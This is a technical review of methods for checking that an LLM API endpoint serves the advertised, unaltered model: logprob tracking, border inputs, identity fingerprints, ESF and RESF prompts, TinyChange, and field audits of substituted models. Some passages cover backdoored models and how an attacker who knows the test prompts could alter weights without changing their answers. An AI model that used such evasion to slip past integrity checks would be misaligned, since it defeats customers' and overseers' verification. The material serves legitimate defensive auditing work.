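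A border input at one provider is more likely than average to be one at another provider of the same model (the odds are 2.4 times as high), but the tester can infer almost nothing from it about other models. The tester therefore has to search for border inputs on each model separately, and may have to search again after a change.

### How many samples a tie needs

For each border input, the tester records 50 answers as the reference and collects three more at each later check. The simplest rule reports a change whenever a token appears in one set but not in the other. If k tokens are tied, all equally likely, and the reference and the check contain n₁ and n₂ answers, the chance of a false alarm is at most

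$$k\left(1-\tfrac1k\right)^{n_1} + k\left(1-\tfrac1k\right)^{n_2}$$

With two tied tokens, 50 reference answers are almost certain to include both, so the first term is negligible. The second term is 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. An unaltered model gives three "Yes" answers one time in eight and three "Sure" answers one time in eight, and in either case the rule wrongly reports a change.

The rule is far less likely to miss a change than to raise a false alarm. If the model has changed and now always answers "Yes", the rule misses this only if all 50 reference answers were also "Yes", a chance of about one in 10¹⁵. Extra reference answers would therefore help little, and the tester has to deal with the false alarms at the time of the check.

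Chauvin and colleagues do this by averaging the total variation distance over five prompts. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in token frequencies. Against a reference split evenly between two tokens, three identical answers score 0.5 and a two-to-one split scores 1/6. An unaltered model therefore averages 0.25, while one that always gives the same answer to a given prompt averages 0.5. If the prompts behave independently, the chance that an unaltered model gives three identical answers to each of the five is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000, compared with one in four for a single prompt. An hourly monitor that raised an alarm at this threshold would still raise eight or nine false alarms a year.

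*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the Stability Monitor, which uses the same prompts for every endpoint and so needs no separate search for each one. It makes 800 short requests per check, converts the first token of each answer into a vector, and compares the vectors with those from a baseline check. It adds up evidence from successive checks, using statistics designed for a monitor that may run indefinitely, and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold. In laboratory trials it usually detected a change at the next check, but it needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

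### Identifying the model

These tests can show that two sets of answers differ, but a customer may also want to know whether the endpoint still serves the model it advertises. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) checks this by asking models to choose at random, which they do poorly. In 30 requests for a random number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

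Bruckner's full set has ten such tasks, including naming a colour or a city and tossing a coin, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. For each of the 40 combinations, the tester compares the endpoint's distribution of answers, P, with the trusted reference's, Q, by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(P) - \tfrac12 H(Q)$$

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If one model always answers 42 and another answers 42 and 37 equally often, the divergence is about 0.31. The tester averages the divergence over the 40 combinations and accepts the endpoint's claim if the result is below a threshold.

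Across 165 models, the typical distance between two halves of the same model's answers was 0.14, compared with 0.46 between answers from different models. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the test rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones.

The same model at two different providers was typically 0.23 apart, so some of what the test measures comes from the serving software or settings. Bruckner flagged ten of 34 such pairs, using the 5th percentile of distances between distinct models as the cut-off. A flagged pair therefore need only be further apart than the most similar 5% of distinct-model pairs. Bruckner overstates the result by writing that the flagged pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do, although the most extreme pair, Llama 3.2 3B on Cloudflare and on Parasail, does differ that much, at 0.72.

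Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, identifies which model is behind an endpoint. His questions, such as "Name a smell", take one-word answers. He put each question to each of 94 models eight times and recorded how often each model gave each answer. Given new answers from an endpoint, he calculates how likely each model was to give them and picks the most likely one.

Unusual answers contribute most. Suppose one model said "petrichor" in six of its eight attempts, another never did, and the formula allows for 20 possible answers. Parikh adds 0.1 to every count so that a single unseen answer can't rule a model out. The estimated probabilities are then 6.1/10 and 0.1/10, so one "petrichor" multiplies the odds of the first model over the second by 61. With forty answers, the method identified the right model 92.5% of the time.

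A method like this always returns one of its reference models. If the endpoint serves a model outside that set, the result will be the nearest relative or another model that happens to answer similarly. Bruckner's threshold test can at least reject a claim without identifying an alternative.

### Changes found in the field

Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the published weights. Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But Perplexity's sample answers were unusually repetitive, and a different sampling setting could explain that just as well as different weights could. Cai and colleagues later found large distances between copies of the same model even at a reputable provider, and concluded that differences in serving software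 can produce false results.

Logprob tracking has covered more endpoints for longer. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which customers might have expected to be more stable, and none were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

These results come from a much cruder rule than the permutation test. With no ground truth to check against, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. An S of 1.0 means that, on average, tokens became about 2.7 times more or less likely. The rule suppresses false alarms well but would miss most small changes, so the count of 37 is a poor guide to how often providers make them.

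They also asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the detected changes looks trivial. On a Chutes endpoint, the token names changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the software that converts tokens into text.

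The smaller B3IT trial checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A change counted as lasting if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. If a model had merely settled on one of two evenly tied answers to each prompt, its average distance would be almost exactly 0.5, so the trial was probably best at catching larger changes.

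Together AI's public changelog corroborates one of the eight changes. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Chauvin and colleagues suspect a similar swap behind two changes to DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, because Together had redirected that model on January 23, but Together's changelog is weak evidence of what the other two companies did.

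Direct confirmation from a provider is rarer still. In December 2025 Stability Monitor reported a change at Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but the cause was harmless. A month earlier, nearly every check of Kimi K2 on DeepInfra had triggered an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, had triggered none. A malicious change would be hard to notice among so many alarms.

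Text that a provider adds to the prompt can also make an honest endpoint fail a test. Parikh cites an experiment from the AgentProv study in which an extra system prompt made Model Equality Testing reject honestly served models 67% of the time. Customers can sometimes detect added text from their bills, because providers usually charge for it. The same one-line question was billed as 1,247 input tokens on Grok 4.7 and 12 on GPT-4o. But five models correctly gave the current date with no extra tokens on the bill, so a normal bill does not rule out added text.

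### Looking for substituted models

In October 2026 Parikh tested 96 OpenRouter endpoints advertised as serving 13 open models, and identified 92 as the advertised model. He also compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model. This second test flagged 22 endpoints, including 18 that the first had identified as the advertised model. All 22 matter to a customer who wants to repeat an experiment exactly, but a customer who suspects fraud can start with the four that failed both tests.

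One of those four was very probably a substitution. An endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, gave answers that matched Google's Gemma 4, while Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates as a match. When asked its name three times, the endpoint answered "Gemma 4" twice. The bills are stronger evidence than a model's account of itself, because models differ in how they divide text into tokens. The endpoint billed three test messages at 20, 43 and 24 tokens, the same counts as Gemma 4, while Maverick's other providers billed them at 15, 40 and 21.

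The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts, and within a week the endpoint had disappeared from its listings. Customers had been reaching the endpoint without choosing it. On the day of the audit, OpenRouter sent it four of ten ordinary requests for Maverick.

The other three cases are less clear. An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 matched the older Kimi K2, but so did other providers' versions of K2.5 when Parikh turned their reasoning off, so the reasoning setting probably explains the match. The developer's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 may have been serving a newer release under the old name, or the right model with added text. The endpoint for DeepSeek V4 Flash matched a different model on each of two days, and Parikh leaves that case unresolved.

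If only one endpoint in 96 is a substitute, a test that wrongly rejects 7.3% of true claims would also flag about seven of the other 95, so false alarms would outnumber the real case. An auditor therefore needs a second kind of evidence, such as the token counts, before accusing anyone.

The failure rate is much higher among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* identified 17 of these services, which 187 research papers had used, and audited three in late 2025. The audit tested eight models at each service, for a total of 24 endpoints. It used LLMmap, a classifier that compares a model's responses to a fixed set of queries with those of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed, and another three matched the right model but at a suspiciously large distance.

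The 11 failures vary in seriousness. Four endpoints sold as GPT-5, GPT-4o mini or DeepSeek-Chat most resembled small open models, such as GLM-4-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, that cost far less to run. Two sold as DeepSeek-Reasoner resembled the version without reasoning. Another four resembled a larger or newer model than the one advertised, from the same developer, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini. A reseller trying to save money would have little reason to make that swap, so the classifier may have confused similar models. The last endpoint matched a dated release of DeepSeek's chat model.

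The audit treats a match to another model as supporting evidence of substitution, not proof. It does not extend its figures to the 14 services it didn't test. The three it tested were popular and offered all the models it needed, so they are not a random sample of the market.

An endpoint could pass the fingerprint test and still perform much worse than the official one. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the official model in this test, but they scored about 37% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with about 84% for the official endpoint.

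## Designing prompts that react to small weight changes

Before handing a model to a host, the owner can use its weights to calculate which prompts' answers would change most if someone later altered the model. Running the checks afterwards requires only ordinary access to the endpoint. A tester who never had the weights has to find such prompts by trial and error.

### From images to text

The idea comes from image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, looked for pictures on which the classifier's scores respond as strongly as possible to its weights. If f(W, x) is the list of scores for picture x under weights W, the sensitivity is the sum of the squares of all the rates at which a score responds to a weight:

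$$S(x) = \left\|\frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W}\right\|_F^2$$

The owner starts from an ordinary photograph, repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises S, and stops before the picture looks odd. In their experiments, He and colleagues calculated S only for the last layer's weights, because every attack they knew of changes that layer.

A single picture can't reveal every change. If a neuron outputs zero for that picture, the weights that carry its output onwards have no effect on the result, so small changes to them don't show. The owner therefore generates a batch of candidate pictures and selects a few, each time choosing the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. The stored fingerprint is these pictures and their correct labels, and any different label counts as tampering.

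In the conference version, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, He and colleagues say their method produces no false positives because an unaltered classifier always gives the same picture the same label. Testing with two of their pictures exposed a poisoned traffic-sign classifier almost every time, compared with 10.6% of the time for two ordinary pictures.

*The Fingerprinting Paradox* reports a broader re-test, with weaker results for the 2019 method. It covers nine combinations of classifier and dataset, with 30 altered models for each. Pictures made by the 2019 method changed label in 13% of cases, compared with 7% for ordinary pictures. Two newer methods, which look for pictures on the boundary between several labels, reached 46% and 49%. A large shift in the scores is of little use to a tester who sees only the label, unless the picture was already close to getting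 a different one.

Language models add a further difficulty because they sample their answers. If an unaltered model answers "Yes" 60% of the time and "Sure" 30% of the time, a single "Sure" is no evidence of tampering. Hu and colleagues adapted two of the image methods to language models by treating the most likely token as the label, and both often flagged intact models. Text also can't be changed by tiny amounts, as pixels can, and calculating S for billions of weights takes a lot of computation. Largely the same team, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Microsoft, developed two methods, ESF and RESF, to deal with these problems.

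### ESF: strong responses and a list of allowed tokens

ESF stands for efficient sensitive fingerprinting. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF*, keep the earlier notion of sensitivity, without the square, but avoid most of the calculation. To raise S by adjusting a prompt, the software would need to differentiate something that is already a derivative. The last layer offers a shortcut. It multiplies a vector a, the output of the penultimate layer, by a matrix of weights W_L to get the logits z. Each logit responds to its own weights at rates equal to the entries of a, so for a vocabulary of V tokens

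$$S_L(x) = \left\|\frac{\partial z}{\partial W_L}\right\|_F = \sqrt{V}\,\|a(x)\|_2$$

Suppose a is (3, 4) and the vocabulary has three tokens. The length of a is 5, and the last layer's sensitivity is √3 × 5, or about 8.7. The vocabulary size V never changes, so the owner only has to find prompts that increase the length of a, and first derivatives are enough for that.

This relation is exact for the last layer. For the rest of the network, Bai and colleagues prove that the layers' sensitivities stay within constant factors of one another, which isn't enough to support their conclusion that raising one raises them all. If the whole network's sensitivity can be anywhere from one to ten times the last layer's, the last layer's could double while the total falls. Their experiment on a small Qwen model is better evidence, because the other layers' sensitivity rose as they raised the last layer's.

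For each model, the experiment generated 2,500 candidate prompts and kept the 500 most sensitive. For each prompt, the owner records the 50 tokens most likely to come first in the answer. The tester later sends the prompt once and reports tampering if the first token is not on the list. If the host samples only from the 50 likeliest tokens, an unaltered model can't fail. But the test can't detect changes in probability among the listed tokens. If "No" was already one of the 50 and its probability rises from 1% to 90%, the altered model passes.

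The tester can also check later tokens, each against its own list. The third token is slightly less informative than the first, because its list has to allow for every way the answer might have begun.

A tester who uses several prompts wants them to react to different weight changes. Changing the last layer's weights by a matrix U shifts a prompt's logits by U × a, where a is the layer's input vector for that prompt. Two prompts with nearly the same a vector will therefore probably miss the same changes. To avoid this overlap, ESF picks the first prompt at random, then repeatedly adds the candidate whose a vector is farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen.

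Suppose the first prompt is A, and candidates B, C and D are 2, 7 and 5 away from it. C is chosen second because it is farthest from A. If B is 6 from C and D is 4 from C, then B is 2 away from its nearest chosen prompt and D is 4 away from its nearest, so D is chosen third.

### RESF: steep but steady answers

RESF (regularized-entropy-sensitive fingerprinting) starts from how much evidence one answer carries. Let p be the original model's distribution over first tokens and p′ the altered model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how strongly an answer from the original model favours p over p′ on average:

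$$D(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{p'_i}$$

If tampering moves "Yes" from 90% to 80% and "No" from 10% to 20%, D is about 0.037. Over 100 answers this adds up to 3.7, so a typical set of answers from the original model is about 40 times as likely under p as under p′.

The owner can't calculate D in advance without knowing what the tampering will be. For a small weight change Δ, however,

$$D \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F(x)\,\Delta$$

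where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the token probabilities respond to the weights. Averaged over all directions that a change of a given size could take, D depends only on the trace of F, the sum of its diagonal entries. Calculating even the trace is expensive, so Hu and colleagues use a substitute, the rate at which the answer's entropy H responds to the weights:

$$S(x) = \|\nabla_\theta H(x)\|_2, \qquad \mathrm{tr}\,F(x) \ge \frac{S(x)^2}{(\ln V)^2}$$

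A large S guarantees that the trace exceeds some minimum, but the trace can also be large when S is small. When two tokens each have a probability of 50%, entropy is at its maximum and its slope is zero, so RESF gives a score of zero to the border inputs that Chauvin and colleagues look for. With two tokens and all else equal, S is largest when the more likely token has a probability of about 82%.

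RESF also penalises prompts whose answers vary a lot, because they make an unaltered model look suspicious. The owner searches for the prompt that maximises

$$J(x) = S(x) - \lambda H(x)$$

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Hu and colleagues justify it with a bound: the chance of getting anything but the likeliest token is at most H / ln V. The bound is wrong. If "Yes" has 90% and "No" 10%, H is 0.33, and for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens the bound is 2.7%, although the true chance is 10%. The proof spreads the remaining probability over the whole vocabulary as its worst case, when that is really the most favourable case. A correct bound is H itself. Lower entropy therefore still limits how often answers vary, but the guarantee is about 12 times weaker.

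The search starts from 20 random tokens. For 500 steps, the software treats the prompt as a set of continuous vectors and adjusts them to raise J. Over another 200 steps, it turns the vectors into real tokens using a search procedure called greedy coordinate gradient.

### Telling tampering from a temperature change

A host may legitimately run the model at a different temperature, but that can change the distribution in only one way, by raising every probability to the same power β and rescaling:

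$$q_i(\beta) = \frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}$$

Halving the temperature makes β equal to 2. The tester sends the same prompt up to 100 times and looks for answers that no value of β can explain.

Rule E deals with unexpected tokens. It reports tampering if a token missing from the recorded list turns up within the first N_E answers, where

$$N_E = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-\alpha_E)}{\ln(1-p_{\mathrm{out}})} \right\rceil$$

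Here p_out is the total probability of all unlisted tokens, and α_E is the false alarm rate the tester will accept. If p_out is 0.1% and α_E is 1%, the formula gives an N_E of 11. It rounds N_E up when it should round down. If p_out is 3% and α_E is still 1%, N_E is 1 and the false alarm rate is 3%, three times what the tester will accept. This could easily happen, because Hu and colleagues list only tokens with a probability above 1%, and the combined probability of the rest can reach 3%.

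Rule P deals with the shape of the distribution. From the 30th answer on, the tester finds the β that best fits the counts, calculates the expected count e_i for each token, and compares it with the observed count n_i:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(n_i-e_i)^2}{e_i}$$

The rule can run 71 times before the 100th answer, so it divides its 5% false-alarm allowance by 71. With three listed tokens, the alarm threshold is 14.5.

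In this invented example, the owner recorded "Yes" at 60%, "Sure" at 30% and "No" at 10%, with a negligible remainder, and a tester has collected 100 answers from each of two endpoints.

| | Recorded share | Endpoint A: observed (expected) | Endpoint B: observed (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 60% | 78 (78.3) | 78 (61.1) |
| "Sure" | 30% | 20 (19.6) | 2 (29.6) |
| "No" | 10% | 2 (2.2) | 20 (9.3) |
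| Best-fitting β | | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| χ² | | 0.02 | 42.5 |

Rule E flags neither endpoint, because every answer is on the list. Endpoint A also passes Rule P, because its counts are what the original model would produce at half the recorded temperature. Endpoint B fails Rule P because "No" is now more common than "Sure", and a temperature change can't alter which of two tokens is more likely. If B had answered in these proportions from the start, the tester could have stopped after about 35 answers. ESF would have passed both endpoints.

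Rule P can't detect tampering that looks like a lower temperature. This is a serious gap when the list is short. With two listed tokens, any shift towards the leading one fits some β perfectly, and with one listed token there is no shape to test. The entropy penalty favours prompts with such short lists.

The χ² formula is also unreliable for rare tokens. If the expected number of unlisted tokens in 50 answers, based on the record, is 0.05, a single one adds 18 to χ² and triggers the alarm. But an unaltered model returns at least one in about 5% of such 50-answer sets.

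### Preparing and maintaining the prompts

Both methods rely on a trusted third party to store the prompts. With ESF, that party can also hold a table of distances between prompts and pick a well-spread set of any size the tester requests. The tester needs the model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, to identify the first token of each answer.

On two Nvidia H20 GPUs, ESF took 147 seconds to generate one prompt for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 299 seconds for Llama 3 8B. Using the gradient of every layer instead took 509 and 1,017 seconds. RESF still needs second derivatives and handles one prompt at a time, so generating 100 prompts for a 7-billion-parameter model took about eight hours on the same hardware, or roughly five minutes each. ESF is faster per prompt, but generating all 2,500 candidates for the Qwen model one at a time would take more than four days.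 During a check, ESF needs one request per prompt and RESF needs up to 100.

The recorded list of tokens must match the host's sampling settings. Many hosts use top-k sampling, which draws from the k likeliest tokens, or top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities together reach p. When Bai and colleagues recorded 50 tokens but let an unaltered model sample from 100, with top-p at 95%, single-prompt checks wrongly flagged it 11.2% of the time. They report only 2.8% for five prompts. This is hard to reconcile with their rule that one unlisted token is enough to flag a model, because under that rule extra prompts cannot lower the false-alarm rate.

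Hu and colleagues recorded at temperature 0.7, with k at 50 and p at 99%. They fit β only over values of at least 1, so the owner should record at the highest temperature the host is likely to use.

ESF and RESF both treat 8-bit quantization as tampering, so an owner who allows the host to serve an 8-bit copy should generate the prompts from that copy. The owner should also record answers with the system prompt the host will use. For image classifiers, *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (Docena, Wahl and colleagues, 2021) allows for differences in hardware and compilers by treating output shifts below a threshold as harmless. ESF and RESF have no such threshold, so a trial run on the host's machines, with weights the owner has verified, is a sensible precaution.

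The owner has to replace the prompts after every legitimate update, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Each check also reveals its prompts to the host. If the tester uses five new prompts a week and never repeats one, RESF's 100 prompts will last 20 weeks and ESF's 500 will last nearly two years.

### Changes that are not random

The theory behind both methods describes an average over random changes. Bai and colleagues model tampering as noise of typical size ρ spread evenly over all d weights. If J is the table of rates at which the logits respond to the weights, the average squared shift in the logits is, for small changes,

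$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\Delta\|^2 = \frac{\rho^2}{d}\,S(x)^2$$

So a more sensitive prompt reacts more to random noise, but an attacker chooses Δ. If a single logit responds to two weights at rates 3 and 4, changing them by 0.3 and 0.4 moves it by 2.5. Changing them by 0.4 and −0.3 is an equally large change, but the effects cancel and the logit doesn't move. In their proof, Bai and colleagues treat S times the size of the change as a lower bound on how far the logits move, but to a first approximation it is an upper bound.

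RESF's theory has the same weakness. Hu and colleagues state that any tampering above a certain size lowers the probability of the most likely token by a minimum amount, but their argument holds only if the change points in the direction that lowers that probability fastest. The border-input theorem covers "almost every direction", which is reassuring for random changes, but an attacker could look for one of the exceptions.

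An attacker who knows five of the prompts can use these exceptions to rewrite the last layer without changing any of those prompts' logits. The change to each token's weights only has to be at right angles to five vectors, one for each prompt, which leaves thousands of independent directions in a layer thousands of entries wide. An attacker who doesn't know the prompts can't do this calculation, so the security of both methods depends heavily on keeping the prompts secret.

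A backdoor may not change the model's responses to some fingerprinting prompts, even if its author knows nothing about fingerprinting, because a good backdoor doesn't affect behaviour on ordinary inputs. Docena and colleagues describe an attack on image classifiers that raises some of the weights leading to the attacker's chosen label and adjusts others to compensate, so that the classifier behaves normally without the trigger. They use a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, to search for an image on which such a change would raise the chosen label's score by a specified margin. The owner can use this image to test for a realistic attack, but has to guess the type of attack, and Docena and colleagues do not treat a pass as a guarantee of integrity.

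The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. *VerIDeep* tested "arbitrary" changes by adding random noise to a single-layer network, which the theory already covers. ESF and RESF were also tested against fine-tuning, backdoors and quantization, which aren't random noise, and five prompts were enough to detect nearly all the altered models. But except in one trial with leaked ESF prompts, nobody had trained those models to keep their answers to the test prompts unchanged.

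## How sensitive the tests are

Each test's measured accuracy depends on which model modifications the researchers tried. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* defines a prompt's sensitivity as the probability that the model's answer to it changes under a given distribution of modifications. A test that detects nearly all heavily retrained models may still miss one that was retrained only slightly, and the published experiments range from one training step to thousands.

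### The TinyChange benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange to find the smallest change that a test can detect. It turns one model into 58 altered copies, on scales where each step doubles the change:

- Ten copies have ordinary fine-tuning, on 1 to 512 examples with one training step per example.
- Ten have LoRA fine-tuning on the same scale.
- Twenty-two have some weights pruned, from about one in a thousand to all of them, either at random or by size.
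- Sixteen have random noise added to every weight, with a standard deviation from about 0.00003 to 1.

Chauvin and colleagues chose real conversations with GPT-4 as the fine-tuning examples because training on them should barely change a similar model. The learning rate, which scales each training step, is only one millionth.

The first study tested 290 altered copies of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. It compared logprob tracking with Model Equality Testing and with a benchmark of 100 abstract algebra questions from the MMLU exam set. Each test used ten answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared.

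| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Reported yearly cost | Yearly cost with ten answers per prompt every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 | about $1.40 |
| Mathematics benchmark | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 | about $3,300 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 | about $1,500 |

The reported costs are for hourly sampling at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. The token counts imply that these costs cover one answer per prompt each hour, so a tester paying $0.14 a year would need ten hours to collect the ten answers for one test. The last column gives the cost of collecting a full set of answers every hour. By either calculation, logprob tracking costs about a thousandth as much as Model Equality Testing.

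Logprob tracking's lead in accuracy over the mathematics benchmark is less certain, because the two intervals overlap. The averages also hide large differences between kinds of change. On pruned models, logprob tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 with about 0.1% of the weights removed, the mildest pruning in the set. To reach the same AUC, the mathematics benchmark needed about 6% of the weights removed, and Model Equality Testing needed half. The choice of prompt hardly mattered for logprob tracking, since the longest one tried, 33 tokens long, improved the AUC by only about 0.01 over the single letter "x".

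TinyChange covers mainly small changes and includes no quantized or replaced models, so Model Equality Testing's low score on it doesn't mean the test would miss a cheaper model served under a false name.

### The B3IT study

Chauvin and colleagues later used TinyChange to evaluate B3IT, their method based on tied answers. This time they used nine models and collected 50 reference answers per prompt instead of ten. They also tested both larger and smaller changes than before, with up to 4,096 fine-tuning steps and pruning of as little as about one weight in a million. An AUC of 0.9 in this study is therefore not directly comparable with 0.915 in the first.

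B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, the best text-only competitor, reached 0.61 for the same money and 0.88 at $67 a year. For models with a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87. Logprob tracking did somewhat better than B3IT overall.

The two studies calculate cost differently. B3IT's $2.20 covers all 15 requests in each hourly check, while the $0.14 for logprob tracking covers only one request out of ten. Counted the same way, B3IT costs roughly one and a half times as much as logprob tracking, not 16 times.

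Model Equality Testing also did better than the mathematics benchmark in the second study, though it had done worse in the first. Its standard settings, with long answers at temperature 1, probably explain much of that weaker result, but differences between the studies in the models and altered copies may have contributed.

B3IT performed better with five prompts and ten answers to each than with one prompt and 50 answers, at the same cost. On the relatively cheap commercial endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, hourly checks would average $0.52 per endpoint per year. By contrast, DailyBench, which ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day, cost $5 a day and closed after 40 days.

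### Why LoRA is harder to detect

None of the methods in the first study detected LoRA fine-tuning well. To find out why, Chauvin and colleagues measured how far each kind of training moved the weights of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. They calculated this distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the weights.

| Training steps | LoRA | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ratio |
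|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 3,000 |
| 16 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | about 1,400 |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 250 |

After 256 steps, LoRA had moved the model about as far as ordinary fine-tuning did in one.

Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's limited rank. A LoRA update to a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, which in TinyChange limits it to eight independent components. At best, it reproduces only the eight largest components of the full update. If a full update had two components of sizes 4 and 3, its total size would be 5, and the best one-component version would have size 4.

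The argument is sound but explains only a small part of the gap. The eight largest of n components account for at least 8/n of the total squared size, so dropping the others can shrink an update by a factor of at most √(n/8). This model's matrices have at most 896 components, so the factor is at most about 11, far below 3,000.

The training set-up probably explains much of the remainder. TinyChange applies LoRA only to the attention layers, and at the same tiny learning rate as ordinary fine-tuning. One of LoRA's two matrices normally starts at zero, so their product grows slowly at first. Developers usually give LoRA a higher learning rate, so LoRA changes in practice may be easier to detect than those in TinyChange.

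The smallest LoRA changes may have no effect. After one step, the weights have moved a total distance of 4.3 × 10⁻⁹, so no single weight can have moved further than that. Near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0001 apart. If a host merges such a small update into bfloat16 weights, rounding erases nearly all of it, and no test could tell the updated model from the original.

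### ESF and RESF by type of tampering

ESF and RESF, which use the original weights to design their prompts, were tested on much heavier changes. Bai et al. and Hu et al. fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. To create backdoors, they put a trigger in 10% of the examples. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

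| Change | ESF, one prompt | ESF, five prompts | RESF, one prompt | RESF, five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 72–100% | 100% | 75–88% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, last three layers | 46–95% | 100% | 50–73% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 56–80% | 99.8–100% | 32–64% | 97.8–100% |
| Backdoor, all weights | 76–100% | 100% | 76–89% | 100% |
| Backdoor, last three layers | 48–96% | 99.6–100% | 59–74% | 100% |
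| Backdoor, LoRA | 63–87% | 99.8–100% | 35–55% | 96.4–100% |
| 8-bit quantization | 43–66% | 99.2–100% | 38–82% | 97.0–100% |
| 4-bit quantization | 56–81% | 99.6–100% | 62–86% | 100% |
| Replacement with another model | 67–100% | 99.8–100% | 64–93% | 100% |

A single prompt does not reliably detect LoRA fine-tuning or 8-bit quantization, which rounds the weights less coarsely than 4-bit quantization. ESF's lowest detection rate was 43.4%, for an 8-bit copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and RESF's was 32.0%, for a Mistral model with LoRA fine-tuning.

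RESF did worse than ESF on LoRA even though it can request up to 100 answers per prompt and ESF requests one. Hu and colleagues did not use ESF as a baseline, and the two papers did not test the same altered copies, so this is only weak evidence that ESF is the better test.

Optimising the prompts improves detection. On LoRA backdoors in the smallest Qwen model, one RESF prompt detected 42% of tampering, compared with 14% for an ordinary prompt under the same detection rules. Checking three tokens of the answer instead of one raised detection to 69%, but the owner has to run the optimisation again for each extra token.

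The detection rate also depends on the choice of prompts. When Bai and colleagues put a backdoor in the last three layers of that model, two randomly chosen ESF prompts detected it 61.6% of the time, compared with 88.2% for two prompts chosen to react to different weight changes.

Hu and colleagues also tested the same model early in its training on poisoned data. After ten steps, one prompt detected the change 37.65% of the time and five prompts 98.80%. Of their experiments, this is the most similar to TinyChange, although the training data are quite different.

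### False alarms when sampling settings change

A provider can change its sampling settings without touching the weights, and this can alter the text as much as switching to a different model. *DistDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 41 models at nine settings. By one of its measures, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved a model's answers by 3.05 on average, while two models from the same family were 2.73 apart. The method therefore keeps references for each model at several settings and matches a new endpoint to the nearest reference. With 115 models in the reference set, it identified the right model 81% of the time.

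RESF tolerates some variation in sampling temperature. On an unaltered Qwen model, Hu and colleagues found a false positive rate of 1.53% at a temperature of 0.7, which they also used for their recordings, and 2.12% at 1.0, where unlikely tokens appear more often. Lowering the temperature makes tampering harder to detect, but at 0.1, RESF still detected at least 84.73% of the backdoored copies with five prompts.

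### Why five prompts appear to cause fewer false alarms

Bai and colleagues report false positive rates of 11.2% with one prompt and 2.8% with five for a host that samples too widely. These rates don't fit ESF's rule that a single alarm is enough, because under that rule the rate for five prompts should be about 45% if the prompts behave independently.

The detection rates from the same experiment do fit the rule. One prompt detected a backdoor in the last three layers 47.8% of the time. At that rate, five independent prompts would detect it 96.1% of the time, close to the 96.8% that Bai and colleagues report.

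The two false positive rates may be swapped. If one prompt had a rate of 2.8%, five independent prompts would have a rate of about 13%, close to the 11.2% in the other column. But the paper's text also gives 2.8% as the rate for five prompts, so this is only a guess.

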